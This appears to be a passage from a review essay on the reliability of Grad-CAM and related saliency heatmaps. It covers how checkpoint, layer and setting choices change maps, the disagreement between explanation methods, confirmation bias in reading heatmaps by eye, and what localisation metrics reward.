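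The choice of checkpoint mattered about as much as the choice of method. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco trained three architectures three times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator. On the same 172 images, Grad-CAM's peak missed the polyp between 10.5% and 93.0% of the time, depending on the network, and HiResCAM's between 2.3% and 65.7%. The ranking of the methods also changed between networks. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in the cues the networks use. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) likewise reports that Grad-CAM maps correlated only moderately between architectures, and much less than within one architecture.

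The choice of method can also change which of several networks ranks best. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared them to find which one's heatmaps changed least late in training. They used 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both an early and a late stage. For each image, they kept the part of each stage's heatmap above 0.2, then divided the area where the two parts overlapped by the total area they covered, so a score of 1 means no change.

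| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is second. With Grad-CAM++, they swap places, and InceptionV3's figure for COVID-19 images falls from 0.720 to 0.404. The paper calls the change in ranking a "complete" reversal, which overstates it, since ResNet50V2 came last both times. Elangovan and Ting warn that a developer could report only the LayerCAM result.

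### Changing only the layer

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested whether a map changes when the user asks about a different class. For images that a network had classified correctly, they made one map for the top class and one for the runner-up, then compared the hottest 5% of pixels in each. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. Their own method, also called CASE, is a variant of Grad-CAM that removes the part of the gradient that a class shares with the classes the network most often confuses it with.

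On DenseNet-201, all six methods passed at the final convolutional layer. When Williamson and colleagues repeated the test at the last normalisation layer, which is closer to the class score, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM failed, each with a p-value of 1. A researcher could defend either layer, because convention recommends the last convolution and the normalisation layer gives the last grid before pooling.

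Williamson and colleagues prefer the convolutional layer because, on average, fewer than 20 of its feature maps are active for any one class, compared with roughly 1,050 at the normalisation layer. They take this as a sign that its features are selective. A simpler explanation for the low count is that each layer in the last block of DenseNet-201 adds only 32 feature maps to those it receives, while the classifier uses all 1,920 that have accumulated by the end. A class activation map made at the final convolution therefore covers a small part of the evidence the classifier uses. It may separate the classes better but explain the prediction less completely.

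Failing this test also does not prove an error, because the top two classes are often similar. A network may well use the dog's head to score both of two similar breeds. The experiment does show that the choice of layer alone can determine whether a method seems to separate classes. The architecture also matters, since Grad-CAM passed on only one of the four networks tested.

Some choices had little effect. When Williamson and colleagues retrained DenseNet-201 with five random seeds on a set of small images, the methods' ranking stayed the same. Changing CASE's setting for the number of confused classes from 1 to 10 also made little difference.

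### Settings, seeds and averages

The most detailed study of settings is older and covers other kinds of saliency map. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used 1,735 photographs and four networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a version of each trained to resist small changes to the pixels. They changed one setting at a time and compared the resulting maps by structural similarity, a measure on which identical images score 1.

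LIME, one of the methods tested, hides random groups of neighbouring pixels and uses the network's resulting scores to estimate how much each group matters. Rerunning it on ResNet-50 with only the random seed changed gave an average similarity of just 0.56 between runs.

Another method slides a grey patch over the image and records how much the score falls. Bansal and colleagues tested it on an image of a tennis ball against a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map, because covering part of the ball hardly affected the score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball. To pick a good patch size, the user needs to know how large the evidence is, which is part of what the map is supposed to show.

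A small change in a map can affect measurements made from it. Changing a 53-pixel patch by one pixel left ResNet-50's maps almost the same, with a similarity of 0.96. But the error in locating the object still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for a typical image and an average error of 0.46.

Papers often report only a method's average accuracy over a dataset, and Bansal and colleagues found that these averages hide how sensitive individual maps are. If one seed gives errors of 0.1 and 0.5 on two images, and another gives 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 both times, even though both maps have changed a great deal. With LIME on ResNet-50, the location error for a single image varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.157, around a mean of 0.295. If this variation were independent across images, the average over 1,735 images would have a standard deviation of only about 0.004.

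Averaging cancels random variation, but not the effect of a setting that pushes every map in the same direction. On one accuracy metric, changing the number of pixel groups in LIME moved the dataset average 130 times as much as changing the seed. A stable average is therefore some evidence of a method's typical performance, but it doesn't show that the single heatmap in a figure is reliable. Researchers who try several seeds or settings are choosing among these individual heatmaps.

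Smoothing, by contrast, made two different networks look more alike than their gradients were. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of copies, the maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient maps of the network trained to resist pixel changes.

It is less clear how much of this applies to CAMs. Bansal and colleagues classify methods based on feature maps as having, in principle, no settings, although the user still has to choose a layer and a weighting rule. Grad-CAM uses no random numbers, so running it twice on the same network gives the same map. But the seed used to train the network does matter, as the colonoscopy networks show.

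### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) gave the conflict between explanations its usual name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw importance values of different methods were not comparable, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction.

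Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement requires the same direction of effect, and signed rank agreement requires both. The last two measures use a chosen set of features instead of the top k. Rank correlation compares the two whole orderings, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Suppose one explanation of an X-ray ranks the tumour first, the mark second and a rib third, while another ranks the mark first, the tumour second and the spine third. Their feature agreement is 2/3, but their rank agreement is 0.

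They applied these measures to six methods, none of them a CAM. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both hide whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 on a ResNet-18, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Much of the disagreement about images may therefore depend on the size of the unit that a method scores. CAMs score coarse cells and then blend them, so neither figure can be assumed to apply to CAMs.

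A second study asked how people settle such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations of one network's predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose the explanation they would rely on and gave a reason. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method was better in general, for instance because of its theory or because it was newer (33%).
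- One explanation fitted the participant's intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP suited data in tables (23%).

Only the second reason lets a false belief confirm itself. A participant who prefers an explanation because it ranks prior convictions as highly as they expected learns nothing about whether the network uses them. The first and third reasons are weak, but a person could apply them before seeing any explanation.

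Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or how easy the software was to use. Five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The often-quoted figure that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do comes from this small group (12 of the 14 people).

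*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a network for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy, so that the developer can control how much the methods disagree. If developers can train for agreement, agreement alone is poor evidence that the explanations are correct.

### When both maps can be right

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that two heatmaps of the same prediction can differ without either being wrong. It attributes most disagreement to differences in how methods measure an effect, not in their quality. Many methods compare the input with a baseline, such as a black image, and a feature that matters against one baseline may not matter against another.

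A small example shows how this can happen. Let A and B be the strengths of two image regions, and let the class score be

s = min(A, 3) + 2B,

with A = 4 and B = 0.5, so the score is 3 + 1 = 4. A gradient method asks how much the score would rise if a region became slightly stronger. The answer is 0 for A, which is already above its ceiling of 3, and 2 for B. A removal method asks how much the score would fall if the region were set to zero, and the answer is 3 for A and 1 for B. The two methods rank the regions in opposite orders, and both are correct. If the removal method replaced A with a typical value of 3.5 instead of zero, the score would not fall at all.

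In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed". They trace disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as how a method defines a feature's absence and what it compares the input with. CAM methods also differ in such choices. Score-CAM masks the image, Ablation-CAM removes feature maps and Eigen-CAM ignores the class score. Elangovan and Ting likewise regard their two conflicting stability rankings as valid, each for its own method.

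This reply is logically correct, because disagreement proves only that the maps do not all answer the same question correctly. The reply is also a good reason to state in a figure's caption which question the map answers. But researchers normally present a heatmap as simply showing that the network used the hot area. A researcher who compares several maps, picks the most convincing one, and then adopts the question it answers has not avoided confirmation bias.

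The reply that methods disagree because they measure different things also doesn't explain every conflict. When LIME gives two different maps for two random seeds, both maps estimate the same quantity, so at least one is inaccurate. And for some parts of an image, all reasonable measures agree. If no change to a region can alter the class score, then its gradient is zero, removing it has no effect, and the choice of baseline makes no difference. A map that highlights such a region is wrong about what the network used.

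### A region that the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a network with such a region in 2024. They removed the final pooling step from VGG-16 so that the last grid kept 14 rows, and they held every weight from the lowest nine rows to the first fully connected layer at zero throughout training. The other five rows still draw on some of the pixels below them, so the part of the image that could not affect any class score was the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24%.

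The network still classified images reasonably well. It ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

They then made two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable strip. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. These composites have a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to produce pictures of one animal on top of another. The second animal makes the test deliberately hard because it activates the same feature maps as the first.

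For a heatmap Λ, enlarged to the size of the image, their measure is

μ = 100 × √(sum of Λ² over the unusable strip) / √(sum of Λ² over the whole image).

A map with no heat in the strip scores 0, and a completely uniform map would score about 49. A score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the squared heat lies in the strip, since 0.227² is 0.052. It does not mean that 22.7% of the heat lies there.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
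|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Seven of the eight methods highlight the cut-off rows, which the later layers ignore. The cause is again the single weight per feature map, which applies at every position, including those rows. HiResCAM assigns them zero because the gradient there is exactly zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test LayerCAM, but its formula would also give zero in those rows.

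They also proved a result about Grad-CAM for a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. Half of the linear layer's weights are zero, so the network cannot use the lower half of the image, apart from a margin at the boundary. All the other weights are random, as they are before training. If there are more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the half the network cannot use. The lower bound on this value grows with the brightness of the patch, whether or not the network uses that patch.

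The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment. With random weights, the sum of the weighted feature maps is as likely to be negative as positive at any position. The ReLU removes the negative values, so the average of what remains is positive. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only untrained networks, so they also trained one.

The experiment shows that these methods can highlight unused regions, but it does not measure how often they do so on ordinary photographs, where the bottom strip seldom contains a second animal of the same class. This error also cannot occur with Grad-CAM at the last layer of a ResNet, because global average pooling weights every position equally. Taimeskhanov and colleagues left ResNet-like networks for future work.

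Eigen-CAM did worse here than a uniform map, yet in the colonoscopy study its peak fell on the polyp more often than any other method's. The two results do not conflict, because the networks and images were different. Eigen-CAM picks out the dominant pattern, which is often a conspicuous object. This helps it in tests of agreement with an outline, but not in tests of what the network used.

HiResCAM scored zero, but its maps were incomplete. They were blank over 61% of the image, including a band of 82 pixel rows (37% of the image) that could have influenced the prediction. The measure μ cannot detect this error because it penalises only heat in the strip, so a map that marked only one corner of the sky in every photograph would also score zero.

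## Choosing a heatmap by eye

When methods disagree and nobody knows the right answer, the easiest way to choose a heatmap is to look at them all and keep the one that makes sense. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, about a third of the reasons people gave for preferring one explanation were based on intuition. But a viewer can only compare a heatmap with what they already expect the network to use.

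### How the expected map wins

A viewer usually knows where the object is before seeing the heatmap. Anyone can find the bird in a photograph, and a radiologist can find the tumour in a scan. If the heatmap highlights the bird, it looks right, and the viewer tends to approve of the network too. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, reports that people tend to infer that a prediction is correct when the map highlights an informative area. However, the viewer is comparing the map with the bird's position, which they already knew from the photograph and did not learn from the network.

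When a heatmap misses the object, the explanation method may get the blame. The framework in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) scores heatmaps of medical images by how well they match the lesion a radiologist marked. The paper attributes Eigen-CAM's low score to the method's use of principal components, which give a more global picture of the image's features. That may well be true, since Eigen-CAM ignores the class. But a low score could also mean that the network used something outside the lesion, and the score alone can't distinguish between these possibilities. The paper correctly calls its score plausibility, but it also treats a match with human judgment as a goal for explanations.

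Researchers have less reason to question a map that fits their expectations. Every CAM method has known faults, so they can always find a respectable reason to discard an unwelcome map. The same faults could also produce a welcome one, because a noisy gradient can move heat onto a tumour as easily as off it. Researchers who change the method or layer after an odd map and stop at the first sensible one have little chance of discovering that a belief is false, as with Wason's number triplets.

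Researchers may also find it harder to notice contrary evidence once they have reached a view. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) describes an experiment in which making a categorical choice made people more sensitive to later evidence that agreed with it. The experiment did not involve heatmaps, but a researcher who decides after three images that the network "uses the tumour" may well judge the next thirty less impartially.

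### Four cases

Suppose a network relies on either the tumour or a mark in the corner of the scan, and an unfaithful map highlights the one the network doesn't use. A viewer who expects the tumour to be highlighted accepts only maps that highlight it.

| Network uses | Map | Heat falls on | Viewer's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | Faithful | Tumour | Accept | A true belief gains support |
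| Tumour | Unfaithful | Mark | Reject | A bad map goes in the bin |
| Mark | Faithful | Mark | Reject | The shortcut goes unnoticed |
| Mark | Unfaithful | Tumour | Accept | A false belief gains support |

The viewer judges the map correctly in both cases where the network uses the tumour, and wrongly in both cases where it uses the mark. Choosing by eye therefore separates faithful maps from unfaithful ones only if the viewer's belief about the network is true. If the belief is false, choosing by eye is worse than choosing at random, because the viewer discards every faithful map and keeps every unfaithful one.

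In practice, a network can use both the tumour and the mark, and a map can highlight both. A single map is some evidence of what the network uses if the researcher chose the method in advance and the method highlights the tumour more often when the network uses it. That evidence weakens once the researcher starts discarding maps that miss the tumour, because with enough attempts a network that uses the mark may produce a map that highlights the tumour.

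### What a single heatmap does to a viewer

Most of the evidence on people concerns users who see a map someone else made. For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with a network's prediction and an explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers hid the class names, so participants could not check the label against the photograph.

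| Images | Correct predictions that participants believed (Grad-CAM) | Wrong predictions that participants believed (Grad-CAM) |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | 70.8% | 55.2% |

Participants' belief in a prediction was only weak evidence that it was right. If half of a network's predictions about birds were right, about 52% of the ones participants believed would be right. For the ImageNet photographs, the figure would be about 56%.

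Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the term is only loosely accurate. Because the class names were hidden, participants had no belief about the species to confirm, and the result could equally reflect a general tendency to agree with a computer. The study also had no comparison group without heatmaps, because those participants would have had nothing to judge. It therefore shows that Grad-CAM maps did little to expose errors, but not how much the maps led participants to believe the predictions.

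Their participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap covered the object, which counts against a simple version of the mechanism in which viewers approve of maps merely for being in the right place. This may be because participants did not know which object to look for. In a separate task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four classes at once and had to pick the correct class. On ImageNet, showing them the class names lowered their accuracy from 51.2% to 49.2% when the network was right. The researchers suggest that names may lead people to favour maps that fit the named object. That would fit the mechanism, but a two-point drop is too small to rely on with 50 participants per study.

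The four-class task was meant to reduce confirmation bias by making people compare explanations. On the bird photographs, participants picked the correct class 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing.

Results in the wider literature are mixed. In Müller's review, which includes *HIVE*, 47 studies compared people who had saliency maps with people who did not. Maps improved performance in 55% of these studies, made no difference in 70% and worsened it in 30%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study could report several outcomes. Several studies found that maps made people agree with the network more often without making them more accurate.

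### Explanation confirmation bias

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, proposed the term "explanation confirmation bias" for judging an explanation by how well it matches what one expected it to show. They studied text instead of images. Their 136 participants read short passages, each with a question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the words that another person had highlighted to explain the answer, and others saw the words that one of two saliency methods had picked out. All participants believed the explanations came from an AI system.

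Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones. When the answer was correct, they also rated the human highlights higher in quality than those from Integrated Gradients, one of the two saliency methods. Pafla and colleagues think this suggests that people share an idea of which words should be highlighted and prefer maps that match it.

People who trusted the AI system more tended to judge fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.38), as did people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). The Integrated Gradients group gave the lowest ratings but judged 81% of the answers correctly, compared with 72% for the group shown human highlights and 79% for the group shown no explanation. These differences between groups were not statistically significant. Overall, participants accepted 48% of the wrong answers.

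The study is better evidence that people can like an unhelpful explanation than that they like it because it matches their expectations. Nobody recorded what participants expected before they saw the highlights. Participants also liked having just the answer highlighted in the passage as much as they liked the human highlights, so they may have valued whatever helped them find the answer quickly. The negative correlation with trust is partly due to the design, because half of the answers were wrong and a participant who trusted all of them would have scored only 50%.

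### Ratings, performance and metrics

People's impressions of a map may be unreliable, and they may also disagree with other ways of judging it. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of evidence in one experiment. The analysis used data from 166 people, mostly graduates in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from only one method, which was Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation traces gradients back to the pixels and tends to highlight edges.

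For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with their heatmaps. They then estimated how accurate the network was on that class and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction and trust.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust | No significant difference between methods |
| Average error in estimating accuracy | Grad-CAM 18.1 points, Guided Backpropagation 20.3, LIME 21.3 |
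| Wrong predictions about single images | Grad-CAM 37%, Guided Backpropagation 39%, LIME 40% |
| Seven mathematical metrics | Guided Backpropagation best on four, Grad-CAM on two, LIME on one |

The trust ratings showed no clear difference between the methods, while Grad-CAM did best on the tasks and Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics. A researcher could have defended a different choice with each kind of evidence. However, Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and on the single images it was significant only against LIME. The trust ratings also do not prove that the methods were equally trusted, since the experiment could have missed a small effect.

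Kares and colleagues also tested whether maps with better metric scores helped people estimate the network's accuracy. Twelve of the 21 combinations of metric and method showed a significant link, and in seven of those a better score went with worse estimates. These links are hard to interpret because the scores varied across only 12 classes, and some classes may have been harder to judge. Still, they give little support to using metrics instead of testing people, or to using people's satisfaction instead of metrics or tests.

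### Experts who stop looking

According to Müller, saliency maps can induce confirmation bias even in AI experts, who find an apparent problem in a few examples and then stop searching for others. Müller cites *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), in which Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues watched 18 machine-learning practitioners look for planted faults in bird classifiers. Participants had heatmaps, lists of the features the network seemed to use, and background information about the birds.

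The original paper labels the behaviour of one of the 18 people as confirmation bias. After seeing a few images, this person concluded that the network relied too much on colour for most species. They then looked at other species and took what they saw as confirmation, without working out which colours or species caused problems or looking for other faults.

Balayn and colleagues report that some participants formed a wrong hypothesis from very few images and did not check it further. Others glanced at an explanation and misread it because it seemed to support what they already thought. Only two participants asked how the software computed the heatmaps, and none considered that the highlighted pixels might be noisy. The study gives no count for most of these mistakes, so it cannot show how common they are among experts.

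The expert who settled on colour was confirming a suspicion about the network, not a hope that it worked. Someone who expects a shortcut can accept an unfaithful map that shows one and reject a faithful map that highlights the object. If the viewer in the four-case table expected the mark instead of the tumour, all four verdicts would reverse.

Participants also tended to start from the network's visible errors. They often forgot that the network might rely on an irrelevant feature even for a class with high accuracy, and some assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified image must be relevant. Both habits would make it harder to notice a shortcut that leads to correct classifications.

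### Researchers who choose among many maps

A user with confirmation bias may trust a wrong prediction. A researcher with the same bias can also make another map, and chooses which one everyone else sees. There is much less direct evidence about this bias in researchers than in users.

The user studies were not designed to measure confirmation bias in choosing a heatmap. Pafla and colleagues and Kares and colleagues gave each participant only one type of explanation. Kim and colleagues' comparison task used four maps from the same method, each for a different class. Müller's review was about performance, so it left out studies that only asked people which method they preferred.

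The closest recent evidence comes from *Explanation Navigator* (2026), in which participants first interpreted explanations and later saw three kinds together on a dashboard. The dashboard contained the information they needed to correct their earlier mistakes, but they did not reliably do so. Some used explanations that seemed to agree with their first interpretation to support it, and others disregarded explanations that conflicted with it. One participant thought two explanations agreed and took this as proof of an earlier interpretation, although the two gave different types of information. This suggests that showing people more explanations may not remove the bias. However, the participants were interpreting explanations selected for them, not choosing one to publish.

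Pafla and colleagues write that they showed confirmation bias themselves when they tried out their machine-made saliency maps before the study. They considered a map good if it highlighted the words they would have chosen, and were "disappointed and frustrated" if it did not. They chose to highlight 15 words in each machine map, partly because people had highlighted about 15 on average and partly because including more words added little further overlap with the human maps. They hoped this would make the machine maps more "human-like".

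That choice was reasonable for comparing human and machine explanations, and they disclosed it. It would be a problem in a paper that used the maps to show what the model relied on, because the researchers would have adjusted a setting towards human expectations before presenting the result. A CAM threshold can be adjusted in much the same way.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether researchers choose CAMs that match their expectations. An experimenter could give researchers a network with a shortcut they don't know about, let them try as many methods and layers as they like, and record which map they put in the paper. For now, the evidence comes from the psychology of confirmation bias, studies of similar situations and a few admissions. It makes the problem likely, but doesn't show how often it changes a published figure.

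### Stories that heatmaps cannot refute

A researcher must decide what a map means as well as which map to use. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps in reinforcement learning, where a software agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The agents played Atari video games, and the maps highlighted parts of the screen.

A survey of 90 papers found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with additional experimental evidence.

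Atrey and colleagues found many of the interpretations subjective, and some impossible to refute. For example, one paper said that the agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. It is unclear what observation could show that the agent had understood the diver correctly. They also argue that researchers' expectations strongly bias which ideas they think the agent has learned. A human player thinks in terms of a ball, a paddle and a plan, and so tends to find these in the heatmap.

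To test such stories, they rewrote each one as a prediction and then changed the game itself:

- **A tunnel in Breakout.** The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and can dig a tunnel through the wall. The gap was brightly highlighted in one map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved or mirrored the bricks. It did not do so consistently, even when they moved the ball and paddle too.
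- **The score in Amidar.** In this game, which resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as strongly highlighted as the player. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the highlighting on the score stayed much the same.
- **Nearby enemies in Amidar.** Enemies close to the player seemed to be more strongly highlighted. The researchers measured this over 1,000 frames and then moved the enemies themselves. After they did so, the correlation between distance and highlighting was close to zero for all five enemies.

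The last test is the most relevant to judging by eye, because the researchers had noticed the pattern themselves while watching the game. They conclude that there was no correlation even before they moved anything, which is slightly too strong. For one enemy the correlation was −0.275, which was statistically clear and in the expected direction. For another it was 0.119, in the opposite direction, so the general rule they thought they saw still failed.

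These experiments used a few saliency methods, none of them CAMs, and agents trained on two games. The Breakout test also compares one heatmap with another, so the inconsistency could come from the saliency method instead of the agent. The test refutes the tunnel explanation but doesn't show what the agent does use. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are suitable for exploring ideas about an agent but are not enough on their own to explain its behaviour.

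As *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues, newer methods that intervene inside a network come closer to producing falsifiable claims. But a medical paper that cites a match between the heatmap and the lesion as support for its model still relies on the kind of reading that Atrey and colleagues criticised.

### New methods judged by appearance

Visual inspection also influences which methods become available. Kim and colleagues observed in 2021 that developers often argued for a new explanation method by showing a few example images in which it looked better than the alternative. Readers cannot tell from these examples how many other images the developers looked at, or whether the better-looking map is more faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, says that visual inspection cannot establish faithfulness. It cites 2018 work by Adebayo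 and colleagues showing that some saliency methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters.

Having people other than the developers judge the heatmaps solves only part of this problem. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compares gradient maps from three networks, one trained normally and two trained to resist small changes to the image. One of these two also smoothed its feature maps. The researchers asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate whether each map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. The students then saw the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible one.

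The researchers picked the images at random, so they could not show only favourable examples. They also shuffled the order and did not reveal which network had produced which map, so the students could not favour the new method by name. These are good safeguards, but the students still could not know which parts of an image each network had used. Their answers can usefully show which maps are easier to read, but not which maps are right.

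Some researchers treat agreement with expectations as a goal. *SketchXplain* (2026), which explains image classifiers with sketches, lists three aims for an intuitive visual explanation: simplicity, quick understanding, and coherence with the user's "beliefs, evidence and hypotheses". Coherence is a reasonable standard for presenting an explanation, since people may misread one they find confusing, but it is a poor standard for deciding whether the explanation is true. If a network relies on a corner mark, a faithful explanation would conflict with a doctor's beliefs, and the doctor needs to see that conflict.

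### What inspection is good for

Looking at heatmaps is quick and needs no outlines or extra experiments. All but one of the practitioners in the study by Balayn and colleagues preferred visual explanations to text, because they could scan several images with little effort. Two-thirds of the practitioners found bugs. Participants identified an average of 3.5 bugs with suitable corrections, and the most successful found seven.

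The faults in that study included shortcuts. One network used the presence of water to recognise hooded mergansers, a species of duck, and another feature was the cactus on which Gila woodpeckers often perched. Five participants quickly became suspicious of such features, but they were using lists of features across many images, so their suspicion was not due to single heatmaps alone. However, other participants noticed irrelevant areas in the heatmaps of correctly classified images while investigating something else.

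Müller finds that saliency maps help most consistently in tasks that involve finding bugs or biases. In two of the reviewed studies, people who saw the maps were less likely to recommend a biased network for sale and more likely to recommend a sound one, though they did not reject the biased network entirely. In one of these studies, the maps helped with shortcuts but not with mislabelled training data. In another study, people could not always tell from the maps whether a network had used the picture or a caption printed on it.

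These successes are compatible with the four cases. If a viewer expects the bird and the map highlights the cactus, the wish to see the bird cannot explain the result. The map may be unfaithful, so the surprise does not prove that there is a shortcut, but the viewer can test for one by covering the cactus and checking whether the score falls, or by collecting photographs of the same species without a cactus. When heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, Selvaraju and colleagues followed up in a similar way by counting the men and women in their training images.

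Someone inspecting heatmaps can suspect a fault only if they look at the relevant images and take an odd map seriously. In a study by Balayn and colleagues, participants did not think to look for faults behind correct predictions until the researchers prompted them.

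## What the evaluation metrics reward

An evaluation metric is a formula that scores a heatmap, so researchers can compare methods without asking anyone which map looks right. However, someone had to choose what the formula rewards, and a wrong map can score well just by having the right position, size or texture. Eshghi and colleagues call evaluation "a persistent source of disagreement" in research on CAMs.

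### Comparing the map with an outline

Localisation metrics compare a heatmap with a box or outline that a person drew around the object.

| Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Box overlap (intersection over union) | Apply a threshold to turn the map into a region, then divide the area shared by region and outline by the total area they cover |
| Pointing game | Count the share of images in which the hottest pixel lies inside the outline |
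| Energy in the box | Divide the heat inside the outline by all the heat in the map |

Suppose a photograph is divided into 400 cells. A cat fills 100 of them, its ears fill 4 of those, and the network recognises cats by their ears alone. A faithful map has the value 1 in the four ear cells and 0 elsewhere. Its overlap with the cat is 4/100 = 0.04, which is below any reasonable pass mark. A map of the whole cat has an overlap of 1, although 96 of its 100 cells had no effect on the class score. The metric is based on the expectation that a network should recognise a cat by the whole cat, so a researcher who uses it to choose a method will tend to choose one that confirms this expectation.

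The other two metrics are less strict. The ear map passes the pointing game and has all its energy inside the outline, but the same is true of the map of the whole cat, so neither metric shows which map is faithful. A faithful map also fails both metrics if the evidence lies outside the outline. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road. A map that highlights the road scores lower on all three metrics, as would one that highlights the mark on a tumour scan.

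Researchers still use these metrics because they have outlines of the objects but don't know what evidence the network actually used. In November 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues reported all three metrics, but warned that they give low scores to faithful maps when a network relies on the object's surroundings.

### Heatmaps and radiologists on chest X-rays

In 2022, researchers compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on a test set of 668 chest X-rays. The methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation and Occlusion. The networks had learned to detect findings including an enlarged heart, lung lesions and support devices (such as tubes and pacemakers). Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings. Three others drew a second set, which served as the human benchmark, and marked the most representative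 point of each finding.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference outlines was 24.0% lower than the radiologists', and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often. Lung lesions had the largest gaps, at 76.2% and 65.9%. The heatmaps did worse on small findings and on long or irregular ones. They beat the radiologists' overlap on two findings, in one case by 128.1%, which partly reflects how much radiologists disagree about borders. The radiologists' highest overlap for any finding was only 0.720.

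These results show that a heatmap is a poor substitute for a radiologist's outline when locating disease, but not that Grad-CAM misrepresented the networks. The researchers point out that overlap can be poor because the network used the wrong evidence and the map showed it correctly, because the network used the right evidence and the map missed it, or because both the network and the map were wrong. The benchmark radiologists also had a different task, since they knew which findings were present and had to outline them, while the networks were trained only to detect whether each finding was present.

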